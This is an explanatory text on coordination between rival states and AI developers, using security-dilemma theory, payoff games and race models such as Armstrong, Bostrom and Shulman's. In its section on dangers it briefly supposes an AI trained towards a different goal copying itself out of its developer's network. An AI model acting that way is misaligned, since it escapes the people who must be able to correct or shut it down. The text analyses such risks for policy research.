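# Coordination Between States and Firms on Advanced AI: An International Relations Approach

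## The parties, the danger and the theory of cooperation between rivals

Coordination on advanced AI is the attempt by rival governments and companies to agree on limits, or at least to match each other's restraint, while each builds systems that could give it an economic or military advantage. These systems are transformative AI, meaning AI that could change the economy and the balance of power at least as much as the industrial revolution did. International relations, the branch of political science that studies how states deal with one another, has theories about when rivals restrain themselves, most of them developed by studying armies, tariffs and nuclear missiles.

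### The parties and their two races

The United States and China matter most. Each is home to several frontier developers, which are companies or state programmes that train models at or near the most capable level. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google lead in the United States, and DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba are among the leading developers in China. Other states control resources that all of these companies need. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, the Dutch firm ASML builds the machines that print them, South Korean companies supply much of the memory, and the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia are building large data centres. None of these states looks likely to win an AI race, but several could slow the progress of those competing in one.

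A race here means competition in which each party gives up safety to gain speed because it fears falling behind. Firms are in one such race, for customers, staff and investment, and states are in another, for wealth and military power.

Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, describes the commercial race in a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection from the American research organisation RAND and the University of Pennsylvania. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had each said in their safety policies that they might relax their safeguards if others did. Outside testers were getting days or weeks with a new model before release, whereas two years earlier companies had sometimes held models back for many months. Brundage accepts that better testing methods explain part of the change, but he argues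 that if they explained all of it, companies would be fixing more of the detectable faults before release. He cites cases such as the flattering version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had to withdraw. This is decent evidence of haste, though some of it could also appear if models had become harder to test.

The race between states raises the stakes of the commercial one. Brundage expects private companies to stay in front with growing government help, and other states to remain close behind the United States, limited mainly by computing power. A government that fears a foreign rival has a reason to regulate its own developers lightly, and developers can cite that rival when they argue for lighter rules. The two races differ in one respect that matters a great deal for any agreement. The American and Chinese governments could each make all their own firms slow down together, but no higher authority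 could make both governments do the same.

### The dangers

Advocates of coordination want to reduce three dangers. One is loss of control, in which advanced systems act against human intentions and people can no longer correct them or shut them down. Brundage observes that it is getting easier to build systems that can work out what people want, but that making sure they act on it is much harder. A system trained towards a different goal might copy itself out of its developer's network because that would make the goal easier to reach.

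People can misuse an AI model even when it works as intended. A terrorist group could use a capable model to help design a pathogen or run a cyberattack that once required a state's laboratories and staff. The political scientist James Fearon, writing in the same collection, considers this a greater threat than war between great powers.

The remaining danger is war over a shifting balance of power. Suppose one government believes that its rival will soon have AI able to disable its nuclear weapons. The rival may promise never to use this advantage, but a deal both sides want can still fail because one will later have the power and the motive to break it. Scholars call this a commitment problem, and it can make striking early look better than waiting. Fearon doubts that AI could make a disarming strike reliable, since the defender can use decoys and isolated networks and the attacker can never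 rehearse the actual strike. Karl Mueller, another contributor, points out that leaders act on what they believe, so even a mistaken fear could start the war. Brundage adds the risk of a "flash war", in which automated systems on both sides escalate before any leader understands what is happening.

Sarah Kreps disagrees about the source of the danger. She argues that the most dangerous period is the long approach to very capable AI, when governments are unsure of each other's progress and misjudge it, and that a faster and more open race could be safer than a slow one. This is more an argument against delay than against coordination, because the remedies she proposes, such as tracking computing power and auditing hardware, require rivals to share some information. The weak point is that rivals in a hurry might not share it, a concern the collection's editors also raise.

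### Anarchy and the security dilemma

In international relations, anarchy means the absence of any authority above states that can enforce their agreements. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, explained why this causes problems even among states that want only to keep what they have. In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes to protect itself make others less safe, so they respond in kind. Before the First World War, Britain needed a navy to protect its shipping, but Germany knew that the same navy could seize German colonies and trade, whatever Britain intended.

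Governments often make the dilemma worse by failing to notice it. A state that knows its own arms are defensive tends to assume everyone else knows it too, so it reads a rival's objection as a sign of guilt. Jervis quotes the American secretary of state Dean Acheson telling the Senate in 1949 that any nation which felt threatened by the NATO treaty should remember the biblical line about the guilty fleeing when no man pursues.

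Jervis argues that the severity of the security dilemma depends on two things: whether attack or defence has the advantage, and whether others can tell offensive preparations from defensive ones. Combining these gives four possible worlds.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Preparations look alike** | Doubly dangerous | A dilemma, but both sides may still find security |
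| **Preparations look different** | No dilemma, but aggression is possible; others get warning | Doubly stable |

AI probably belongs in the upper row. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also in the RAND collection, argue that its civilian and military uses are deeply mixed and often identical in function. Which column it belongs in is open to dispute. If Fearon is right about nuclear weapons, defence of the homeland keeps its advantage unless AI could make a first strike work. Beliefs about which side has the advantage also matter. European leaders in 1914 acted on the belief that attack had the advantage, which trench warfare then showed to be wrong.

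Later work complicates this picture. Fearon (2018), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy*, showed that states can arm wastefully even when they are certain of each other's aims. Paying for arms to deter a rival makes the status quo worth less to a state, which in turn adds to the rival's need to arm. Better communication alone would not solve this problem. Trager (2024), in *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, extended Fearon's model and found conditions under which a greater offensive advantage leads to better outcomes, so the columns of the table are only a guide. Jervis (2001), in *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?*, described a "deep" security dilemma that reassurance cannot resolve. Both sides would give up expansion in return for safety, but technology, or the fear that the other's relative power is growing, prevents them from getting it.

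### Three games

Game theory reduces such situations to choices and payoffs. Suppose two states, A and B, each choose whether to hold back on AI ("cooperate") or race ("defect"). In the tables below, outcomes are ranked from 4 (best) to 1 (worst) for each state, and A's number comes first. An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own. The equilibria given here exclude those in which players choose at random.

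In the **prisoner's dilemma**, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing instead of 3. If B races, A gets 2 by racing instead of 1. B reasons the same way, so the only equilibrium is the lower right cell, where both race, even though both prefer the upper left, where both hold back.

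The **stag hunt** is named after a story by Rousseau. If all the hunters stay at their posts, they will catch a stag and eat well, but if one runs off after a rabbit, the others get nothing. In this game, each side wants to cooperate if the other will and to defect if it won't.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Mutual restraint and a mutual race are now both equilibria, and which one results depends on how much each side trusts the other. If the ranks are treated as amounts, and p is the probability A assigns to B holding back, then holding back is worth 4p + 1(1 − p) to A and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p). A therefore holds back only if p is at least 1/2. If being left behind is less harmful, so that its payoff rises from 1 to 1.5, the threshold falls to 1/3.

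That calculation illustrates the fear of being exploited, which Jervis considered the strongest force in the security dilemma. A state that can survive being cheated can wait to see what the other does. American officials disagreed about whether the United States was in that position when they considered a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Opponents thought the country's margin of safety was wide enough for it to avoid disaster even if the Soviet Union gained a lead, while supporters thought a Soviet lead would almost certainly result in catastrophe.

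**Chicken** arises when a mutual race is the worst outcome for both.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

A game of chicken has two equilibria, and in each, one side races while the other gives way. Each side therefore gains by convincing its rival that it will never stop, but if both bind themselves to racing, the result is disaster. Making the race more frightening does not by itself produce restraint, since it may only turn a prisoner's dilemma into a game of chicken.

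### Repeated play and three conditions for cooperation

Repeated interaction between states changes the prisoner's dilemma more than anything else. Suppose two states play the game round after round with no known end, and each will respond to a defection by racing in every later round. A state that defects gains one point now (4 instead of 3) but loses one in each later round (2 instead of 3). If it cares enough about those later rounds, it holds back, and mutual restraint becomes an equilibrium without an enforcer. Jervis suggests breaking one large bargain into many small ones, so that a single betrayal does the victim little harm and each side can check the other's conduct before continuing.

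In *Achieving Cooperation Under Anarchy*, Robert Axelrod and Robert Keohane (1985) named three conditions that favour cooperation between rivals. The first is common interests, which depend on how leaders see the payoffs as well as on the payoffs themselves. The second is a long "shadow of the future", meaning that the parties expect to keep dealing with each other and learn quickly and reliably what the others have done. The third is a small number of players, because in a large group it is hard to spot a cheat and harder to punish one without hurting everyone else.

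AI meets the three conditions for cooperation to different degrees. Governments share some interest in cooperating because none of them gains from a system that nobody controls. The shadow of the future, or the prospect of later dealings, is the most doubtful condition. If a state believes that whoever reaches transformative AI first will win for good, it won't expect anyone to be able to punish it later. The number of parties is small if only the two states are counted, but much larger once the developers, chip suppliers and data-centre hosts behind them are included.

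### Why realists expect little and institutionalists expect more

Realists, who hold that competition for power and security governs relations between states, would not find this encouraging. In *The False Promise of International Institutions*, Mearsheimer (1994) starts from five assumptions: states have no authority above them, have some capacity to hurt each other, cannot be certain of each other's intentions, want to survive, and think strategically about how to do so, with imperfect information. He argues that states still often cooperate under these conditions, but that security competition limits how far. Institutions, which he defines as agreed rules for how states compete and cooperate, mostly reflect the distribution of power and have little effect on how states behave.

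Realists see two obstacles to cooperation: cheating and relative gains, the worry that a deal will help the rival more. In a passage from *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988) that Lieshout quotes, Joseph Grieco argued that a state will refuse or leave an arrangement that brings it large gains if it thinks its partners are gaining more. This concern can turn the stag hunt above into a prisoner's dilemma. If each state subtracts half of its rival's payoff from its own, mutual restraint is worth 2, racing against a restrained rival 2.5, a mutual race 1, and being left behind −0.5. The game becomes a prisoner's dilemma once the weight on the rival's payoff passes one third, and below that it remains a stag hunt.

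Institutionalists share some of the realists' premises. Keohane and Martin (1995), in *The Promise of Institutionalist Theory*, treat states as self-interested and assume that no higher authority can enforce agreements between states. They expect cooperation only where states have significant common interests, and claim that institutions then help by supplying information, making promises more credible and making it easier to reciprocate. Much realist pessimism assumes that states plan for the worst, but a state with better information has less need to do so. Keohane and Martin also note that Mearsheimer forecast in 1990 that NATO might break up and the European Community might weaken, yet five years later both were taking in members.

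Institutionalists answer that the importance of relative gains varies. Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, found that they obstruct cooperation between two actors, but much less if the underlying game is not already a prisoner's dilemma, and less again with more than two competitors. The contest between Washington and Beijing over AI is close to the two-player case, where Grieco's worry applies most strongly. But Keohane and Martin also report Snidal's finding that relative gains have little effect when the absolute gains from cooperating are large, and avoiding a shared catastrophe would be a very large gain, provided both governments believe the danger is real. Jervis (1999), in *Realism, Neoliberalism, and Cooperation*, argues that realists and institutionalists disagree less about how much conflict there is than about how much of it is unnecessary.

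### The order of the work

A government or company that wants to coordinate must therefore first work out which game it is in, since a remedy for mistrust does little to restrain rivals who would race even if they trusted each other. It then needs to assess what makes the race dangerous, test whether restraint could last without an enforcer, and estimate how much time a lead or a pause (a temporary halt to advancing frontier capability) would gain. It can then choose the terms of an agreement, followed by its members and an institution to support it. Next, it needs verification, the means by which parties check that others are keeping an agreement, and a plan for deterring and answering a breach. Finally, it needs a way for firms to take part without breaking competition law, and someone to open the talks.

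## Working out which game the rivals are playing

A prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt need different remedies. In a prisoner's dilemma, a government would race even if it had proof that its rival would hold back, so the remedy is enforcement through penalties or rewards that change what each side gets. In the prisoner's dilemma table above, a penalty on racing worth more than one point would make holding back the better choice whatever the rival did. In a stag hunt, the remedy is reassurance that the other side will hold back too.

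A government that mistakes a prisoner's dilemma for a stag hunt will rely on promises that its rival has a strong incentive to break. A government that makes the opposite mistake will speed up its AI development to protect itself. Its rival may then conclude that restraint is hopeless and speed up too, which starts a race that neither wanted.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, reduce the question to a single inequality. Two identical countries each choose a normal or an accelerated path to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can substitute for human thinking on most or all economic and military tasks. The country that gets there first receives A and the other receives B. If either accelerates, both pay a shared cost c, which represents the added risk of disaster. A country that stays cautious while its rival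 accelerates still has some chance x of coming first, but less than one half. Accelerating against a cautious rival therefore raises a country's chance of winning from 0.5 to 1 − x, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

If c is larger than the left-hand side, the game is a stag hunt. With A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25, for example, the threshold is c = 2. Much of the dispute about the AI race is over how much the winner gains and how large the shared danger is.

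### The argument for a stag hunt

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race to superintelligence (AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks) is a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. People who want the United States to race assume that superintelligence would give its first developer a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear powers, and that governments are rational, understand this, and put their own survival first. Katzke and Futerman don't defend either assumption, but argue that anyone who accepts both should be afraid to race.

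One danger is the early strike described above, which rivals might aim at data centres and chip plants, perhaps using cyber or conventional weapons in the hope of keeping the war small. The racing state could avoid this if its rivals didn't understand the stakes, but then it would have no need to race against them. It could try to hide the project, but a project that large would be hard to hide. Or its rivals might hold off because they expected to win, but that implies a race so close that nobody has time for safety.

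Katzke and Futerman also argue that a decisive advantage makes loss of control more likely. A state would need AI capabilities to improve extremely fast to get far enough ahead before others could respond, which would leave little time to develop ways of controlling them. Even a controlled system would give a few people enormous power over their own country, so an American victory might destroy the democracy it was supposed to protect.

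In Katzke and Futerman's payoff table, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If the table is read as their argument requires, a state that races alone gets 2 and a state that holds back alone gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is at least a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. This is why they think that imperfect verification could be enough, and that fear of the conflict that would result from racing might make strong enforcement unnecessary.

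The argument is convincing against the idea that a country could race safely to a decisive victory, but less so for a state tempted to cheat on an agreement that is otherwise working. A secret project would avoid some of the risk of attack, and a ruler who expected to control the system might welcome the concentration of power. The case for a stag hunt then depends mostly on the risk of losing control of the AI, and Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely that is.

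They also give an example in which racing is rational. Suppose American leaders see a 10% chance of losing control of their own superintelligence, but a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States doesn't. If they consider a Chinese victory as bad as losing control, they will build one. Reassurance would have to lower that 20%.

### The argument that racing dominates

Opponents doubt that any reassurance could be strong enough. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that governments worried enough about AI to want a treaty would also see that falling months behind might be permanent. They would then be tempted by breakout, a secret or sudden advance that breaks an agreement to gain a lead, and this temptation would make any arms control unstable. The writer Hunter Ash argued in 2026 that nuclear deterrence is a poor model. A country can build nuclear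 weapons without firing them and can retaliate if attacked, but building a superintelligence and using it are the same act, so the loser has nothing to retaliate with. Ash concluded that restraint makes sense only if the probability of catastrophe is well above 50%.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an August 2026 LessWrong post that quotes both writers, disputes this figure. If neither side builds superintelligence, nothing changes, so a state whose rival holds back is choosing between the status quo and a gamble on victory or catastrophe. If catastrophe is k times as bad as victory is good, the gamble is worth taking only when the probability of catastrophe is below 1/(1 + k). That is 50% when k is 1, 10% when k is 9 and 1% when k is 99. The threshold doesn't depend on how bad losing the race would be, because a state can't lose to a rival that has stopped.

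This is a good answer to Ash, provided that leaders think catastrophe would be many times worse than victory would be good. A reader of the post objected that they might not, because superintelligence could let people live almost indefinitely instead of dying of old age. The post's author replied that government officials aren't taking life extension into account, though the heads of AI companies might be.

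*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) makes the strongest formal case that racing dominates. Two players decide when to deploy AGI. The first to deploy takes nearly everything, but a failure ruins both. If the rival is going to deploy anyway, a player faces the same risk of ruin whether it moves first or waits, so the severity of ruin doesn't affect the choice. Under some conditions, which Tan calls the "suicide region", rational players deploy even though they expect a net loss. This region grows as ruin becomes more severe, because the expected payoff from deploying falls while the incentive to deploy first stays the same. For the same reason, Tan expects that smaller disasters, or "warning shots", will not slow the race.

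Tan contrasts this result with that of Abraham and colleagues, in whose model countries choose before a race has begun. The two results are compatible, because shared ruin cancels out of a state's decision only if the rival will race regardless. If the rival would stop too, the state's own restraint removes the danger, so the size of the danger matters a great deal. Tan shows how hard it is to leave a race once both sides expect it to continue, but does not show that two governments able to stop together would refuse to.

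Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, reaches a similar position from the opposite starting point, a one-shot prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China that ends in mutual sabotage. Adding powerful new weapons, repeated play or pre-emptive strikes to this model makes the rivalry worse, while adding existential risks that build up over time could create the conditions for cooperation.

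### Would winning be decisive?

The arguments so far mostly assume the winner would take nearly everything. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt this. A state with very advanced AI could probably dominate one with today's systems, but might not dominate a rival only slightly behind. They cite earlier work on technologies such as electricity, and this work suggests that AI is unlikely to bring military dominance quickly. Military strength may still depend on large numbers of weapons such as drones, which take time to build.

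A large lead would also be hard to keep. AI companies are generally thought to have reached level 2 or 3 on a five-level security scale, where level 5 means they could stop the most determined operations by well-resourced states. A rival could steal a leading model because of this weak security. It could also train its own model on the leader's outputs, and it might turn to sabotage if it was about to lose. If AI began to improve itself rapidly, one state could pull far ahead, but it would also be more likely to lose control of its systems, in which case no state would win.

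Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that none of this is conclusive. AI might help developers protect their models, for example. But their doubts weaken arguments on both sides of the debate, because a less decisive victory gives a state less reason to race and its rival less reason to start the preventive war that Katzke and Futerman fear.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use four payoff tables to show how the game changes as they add their arguments. The table below gives one state's payoffs, which are meant only as a ranking.

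| Outcome for one state | Case for racing | Counting the dangers | Doubting a decisive win | Adding the benefits of cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| It races alone | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| It alone holds back | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last step, which raises the payoff for mutual restraint from 3 to 5, matters most because it turns the game into a stag hunt. Before it, in the third column of payoffs, racing is as good as holding back if the rival holds back and better if the rival races, so a cautious government might still race. The increase represents benefits such as a lower risk of war, and sceptics could reasonably question how much of it two suspicious governments would get. On the other hand, the payoff for being left behind stays at 0 throughout, when it should probably rise as winning becomes less decisive. A higher payoff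 there would make restraint less risky.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race, a certainty they consider unrealistic. In July 2025 they argued that no race to AGI was yet under way, citing three signs that can change quickly: governments were investing relatively little at the frontier, researchers still moved between countries, and many leading models were open for anyone to download.

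### Four variables and four worlds

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, combine these considerations in one model. Two states each choose to race towards superintelligence or to pause. A pause here means putting safety first for a time, and one of the states still wins eventually. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 1 − W, and a catastrophe costs both states C. Four variables determine what they do:

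- **The capability gap (Δ)** is the leader's advantage in computing power, research and economic resources. It is 0 when the two are equal.
- **The winner's advantage (W)** is how much better off the winner is than the loser. It runs from 0 (no difference) to 1 (winner takes all).
- **The cost of lost control (C)** is measured against the value of a safe win. It can be far greater than 1, since extinction could be much worse than victory is good.
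- **Technological uncertainty (σ)** makes the result of the race harder to predict.

Roussel and colleagues assume that a winner who raced causes a catastrophe 15% of the time, and that a winner who paused never does. They base the 15% on surveys of AI researchers. In one, with more than 2,700 respondents, between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of outcomes as bad as extinction, while median estimates of extinction itself are often around 5%. But respondents were estimating the danger from AI in general, whereas the choice between racing and pausing depends on how much of that danger a pause would remove, which nobody has measured.

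Depending on the four variables, the states end up in one of four "worlds":

| World | What the states do | When it arises |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe Harmony** | Both pause | Catastrophe looks so costly that racing isn't worth it |
| **Trust** | Each pauses if it expects the other to, as in a stag hunt | Catastrophe outweighs the gain from racing alone, but not the fear of being left behind |
| **Preemption** | Both race | The fear of a rival's victory outweighs the fear of catastrophe, especially when the two are nearly level |
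| **Subversion** | The leader pauses and the laggard races | The leader is likely to win anyway, and the laggard sees a chance to overtake |

The prisoner's dilemma falls under Preemption. Subversion is a useful addition because it fits neither standard diagnosis. In Subversion, the leader is already willing to stop, so reassuring it achieves little, and the laggard would race even if it fully trusted the leader.

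### A worked example

The following numbers are an illustration made for this text. Two equally capable states are in a winner-takes-all race, so W = 1. If both pause or both race, each has an even chance of winning, and if only one races, it wins. Racing by either or both carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. One state's average payoffs are:

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **State pauses** | 0.5 | −0.15C |
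| **State races** | 0.85 − 0.15C | 0.425 − 0.15C |

When both race, for instance, a state has half of the 85% chance that things go well, which is 0.425, minus 15% of C.

Suppose C = 2, so that catastrophe is twice as bad as victory is good. If the rival pauses, a state gets 0.55 by racing and 0.5 by pausing. If the rival races, it gets 0.125 by racing and −0.3 by pausing. Racing is better in both cases, yet both states would prefer a joint pause to a joint race, so this is a prisoner's dilemma.

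If C = 4, racing against a paused rival gives 0.25, so pausing is the better reply and the game becomes a stag hunt. The change happens at about C = 2.33, where the payoff from racing, 0.85 − 0.15C, equals the 0.5 from pausing.

A state that estimates C at 4 still has to decide whether to trust its rival. If p is the probability that the rival pauses, then pausing is worth 0.5p − 0.6(1 − p) and racing is worth 0.25p − 0.175(1 − p). Pausing is better only if p is at least about 0.63. At C = 10 the threshold falls to about 0.27, so a state needs less trust in its rival to pause when the shared danger is greater.

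The right-hand column also shows Tan's cancellation. Against a rival that races, racing is better by 0.425 whatever the value of C. This result depends on the assumption that two racers are no more dangerous than one. If a second racer raised the risk from 15% to 20%, pausing would be better even against a racing rival when C exceeded 8.

The point at which the game becomes a stag hunt depends heavily on the assumed risk that racing leads to catastrophe. If that risk were 5%, C would have to exceed 9, but at 30% it would only have to exceed 0.67. Two advisers could agree on the value of winning and on how bad losing control would be, and still recommend opposite policies because they disagreed about this probability.

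### What moves rivals from one world to another

Roussel and colleagues derive two thresholds for each state. Let L be the state's chance of losing when both sides make the same choice, and let B = 0.15/σ, which measures how much racing helps. With a 15% risk, the state pauses alongside a pausing rival if

C ≥ (W/0.15)(1 − e^(−B))L − 1,

and it pauses even against a racing rival if

C ≥ (0.85W/0.15)(e^B − 1)L − 1.

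For equal states, L is one half. As uncertainty approaches zero and W is 1, the lower threshold approaches 2.33, the same figure as in the example. Other values give these boundaries:

| Equal states | Both race | Trust | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| W = 1, σ = 0.1 | C below 1.59 | 1.59 to 8.86 | above 8.86 |
| W = 1, σ = 0.2 | C below 0.76 | 0.76 to 2.16 | above 2.16 |
| W = 0.7, σ = 0.1 | C below 0.81 | 0.81 to 5.91 | above 5.91 |

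A pause is easier when winning brings less of an advantage and when uncertainty is greater. Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their formulas one side always wins, and σ only sets how much a lead or extra speed improves a side's chances. The safer conclusion is that states have less to gain from racing when luck matters more to who wins.

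A capability lead has a larger effect. With W = 1, σ = 0.1 and a capability gap of 0.2, both states race if C is below 1.35, only the laggard races if C is between 1.35 and 3.56, and both pause if C is higher, so no value of C produces the Trust world. A leader that wants the laggard to stop would then need to offer it a share of the benefits, which lowers W, or find a way to penalise racing.

Leaders act on the harm they expect, which may be far from the true harm. Roussel and colleagues argue that the harm leaders expect from losing control has been rising. They cite the 2023 open letter for a six-month pause, which gathered over 30,000 signatures, the declaration on AI risks that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park that November, and the safety institutes that governments then set up. This is good evidence that officials had heard the warnings, but weaker evidence that they would give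 up a lead in response. In July 2025 the American government published an AI Action Plan with "Winning the Race" in its title. Roussel and colleagues themselves consider the current scope for a moratorium limited, even though two of them work for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter and has called for a ban on superintelligence.

Each government also needs to know what the other believes. In the worked example, a state that puts C at 4 will race if it thinks its rival puts C at 2, because the rival would then race whatever the first state did. Abraham and colleagues therefore treat a shared assessment of the risks as the starting point for cooperation, and verification as the means of acting on it.

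### Evidence for one game or the other

An analyst can learn little about which game rivals are playing from the fact that they are racing, since states may race in either game. The most useful evidence shows what a government would do if it no longer feared its rival.

| Evidence | Suggests a prisoner's dilemma | Suggests a stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Response to good evidence that the rival has slowed | Keeps accelerating | Slows too |
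| Leaders' private estimates of the danger | Too low to outweigh the gain from winning | High enough to outweigh it |
| How long a lead lasts | Long enough to turn into military power | Rivals soon catch up |
| Attitude to inspection | Wants it only for the rival | Offers to make its own restraint visible |

How a government responds to a rival's slowdown is the most direct test of which game it is playing, but governments can disagree about whether the slowdown is real. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a 2025 study by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, which found that neither public rhetoric nor evidence on investment supported the view that China was racing to AGI. An American official who accepted this finding and still wanted to accelerate would be acting like a player in a prisoner's dilemma. An official who wanted to accelerate because they thought the finding naive might be in a stag hunt, and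 better information could change their mind.

Public statements are weaker evidence because they require little sacrifice. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* notes that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk have put the probability of catastrophe at 10% or more, and that Xi Jinping has mentioned loss of control in a speech. Delaying a model or diverting a large amount of computing power to safety work would reveal more. Refusing inspection is also ambiguous, because a government that intends to comply may still have military secrets to protect.

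An analyst should diagnose each government's game separately, since a leader and a laggard, or a worried state and a confident one, may face different payoffs. It can help if one side proposes a small, checkable limit that takes effect only if the other also accepts it. A government in a stag hunt has reason to agree, but one in a prisoner's dilemma might agree and then cheat, which is a reason to start small, as Jervis suggested.

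Which game the rivals are playing may remain unclear for some time. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that the effects of advanced AI on international relations are very hard to predict, since both the technology and societies' responses to it are uncertain. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that governments facing this uncertainty take measures that don't depend on winning the race or slowing it, such as making the AI ecosystem more resilient and preparing to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces. These measures could also make a pause less risky, because falling behind would be less dangerous.

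## Estimating what makes a race more dangerous

The games in the previous section give each side two choices, to race or to hold back. In practice, a developer or government can give up a little safety or a lot, for example by shortening a round of testing by a week or skipping it altogether. Economists and political scientists have built models in which each party chooses how much safety to give up, usually only once. These models help analysts judge which conditions make a disaster more likely and which policies might change those conditions.

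### Racing to the precipice

Much of the later work builds on a model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. The model has four main ingredients:

- **Capability (c)** is a team's skill at building AI. Each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum, μ.
- **Safety (s)** is the level of precautions a team chooses, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete).
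- **Enmity (e)** measures how much a team minds losing. Its own success is worth 1 to it, a disaster is worth 0, and a rival's success is worth 1 − e. When e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.
- **The number of teams (n)** is fixed from the start.

Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability, c, minus its level of precaution, s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The other teams' precautions make no difference because those teams never finish their AIs.

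Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s and the laggard accepts defeat, the laggard's expected payoff is (1 − e)s. To overtake, the laggard has to set its own safety just below s − Δ, which gives it a payoff of about s − Δ. Overtaking is worthwhile if

s − Δ > (1 − e)s, or equivalently s > Δ/e.

The leader therefore chooses s = Δ/e, or complete safety if Δ/e is more than 1. More safety would let a rival overtake it, and less would add risk without improving its chance of winning. The risk of disaster is 1 − Δ/e.

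With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.3 and the risk of disaster is 70%. If enmity falls to 0.5, safety rises to 0.6 and the risk falls to 40%. At an enmity of 0.3 or less, the leader takes every precaution. If the two teams are level, neither takes any precautions, no matter how small their enmity. The laggard never overtakes in this model. The leader causes the disaster by cutting its own safety to stay in front.

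"Enmity" is a slightly misleading name because e also depends on how bad a disaster would be. Two governments that hate each other could still behave cautiously if they feared disaster enough. In the notation of the previous section, where W is the winner's advantage and C is the cost of catastrophe, e equals W/(1 + C). A winner-takes-all race with C = 2 has an enmity of one third, so a lead of 0.3 leaves a 10% risk. With C = 4, enmity falls to 0.2 and the same lead leaves no risk.

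This contradicts Tan's model, in which the size of a shared catastrophe deters nobody. The results differ because Tan's players face the same danger whoever deploys first, whereas a laggard in the model of Armstrong and colleagues can win only by being less careful than the leader, which makes a disaster more likely. Tan also cites a 2025 finding by Growiec and Prettner that people become more impatient as existential risk rises, and so invest less in reducing it. The model of Armstrong and colleagues fits better if the party trying to overtake would cut corners, and Tan's fits better if that party would be about as careful as its rival.

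### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues compare three information conditions. In one, teams know nobody's capability, including their own, and all choose the same safety, μ/(en). In another, each team knows only its own capability and chooses c/(en − e + 1), so weaker teams take more risks. In the last, everyone knows everything, as in the derivation above. In each case safety can't go above 1. Averaging over all the capabilities the teams might have gives these risks of disaster:

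| Teams (n) | Maximum capability (μ) | Enmity (e) | Know nothing | Know only their own | Know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 5 | 0.5 | 0% | 3% | 10% |
| 5 | 5 | 0.5 | 0% | 1% | 22% |

Adding teams usually makes a race more dangerous. When every team's capability is known, this is mainly because the top two teams are likely to be closer in capability. The average lead with n teams is μ/(n + 1), so going from two teams to five cuts it from a third of μ to a sixth. When teams know nothing about capabilities, adding teams lowers each team's chance of winning, so each loses less by making its own AI riskier.

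The exception is in the "know only their own" column, where adding three teams lowers the risk from 3% to 1% when μ is 5. In that condition only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

Ignorance is always at least as safe as the alternatives, but when teams know their own capability, also learning their rivals' can make the race safer or more dangerous. When μ is large, capability matters far more than cutting corners. A disaster among teams that know only their own capability then requires all of them to be weak, which is very unlikely, while a disaster among fully informed teams requires only that the top two be close. When μ and enmity are both low, full information can be safer, as in the second row. Armstrong and colleagues write in their summary that more information increases the danger, but under their own formulas this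 isn't always true.

In 2013, "Racing to the Precipice" described the condition of complete ignorance as close to reality, because researchers knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. Frontier developers now have a much better idea of what their systems can do, so the practical choice is whether to share that knowledge or keep it private.

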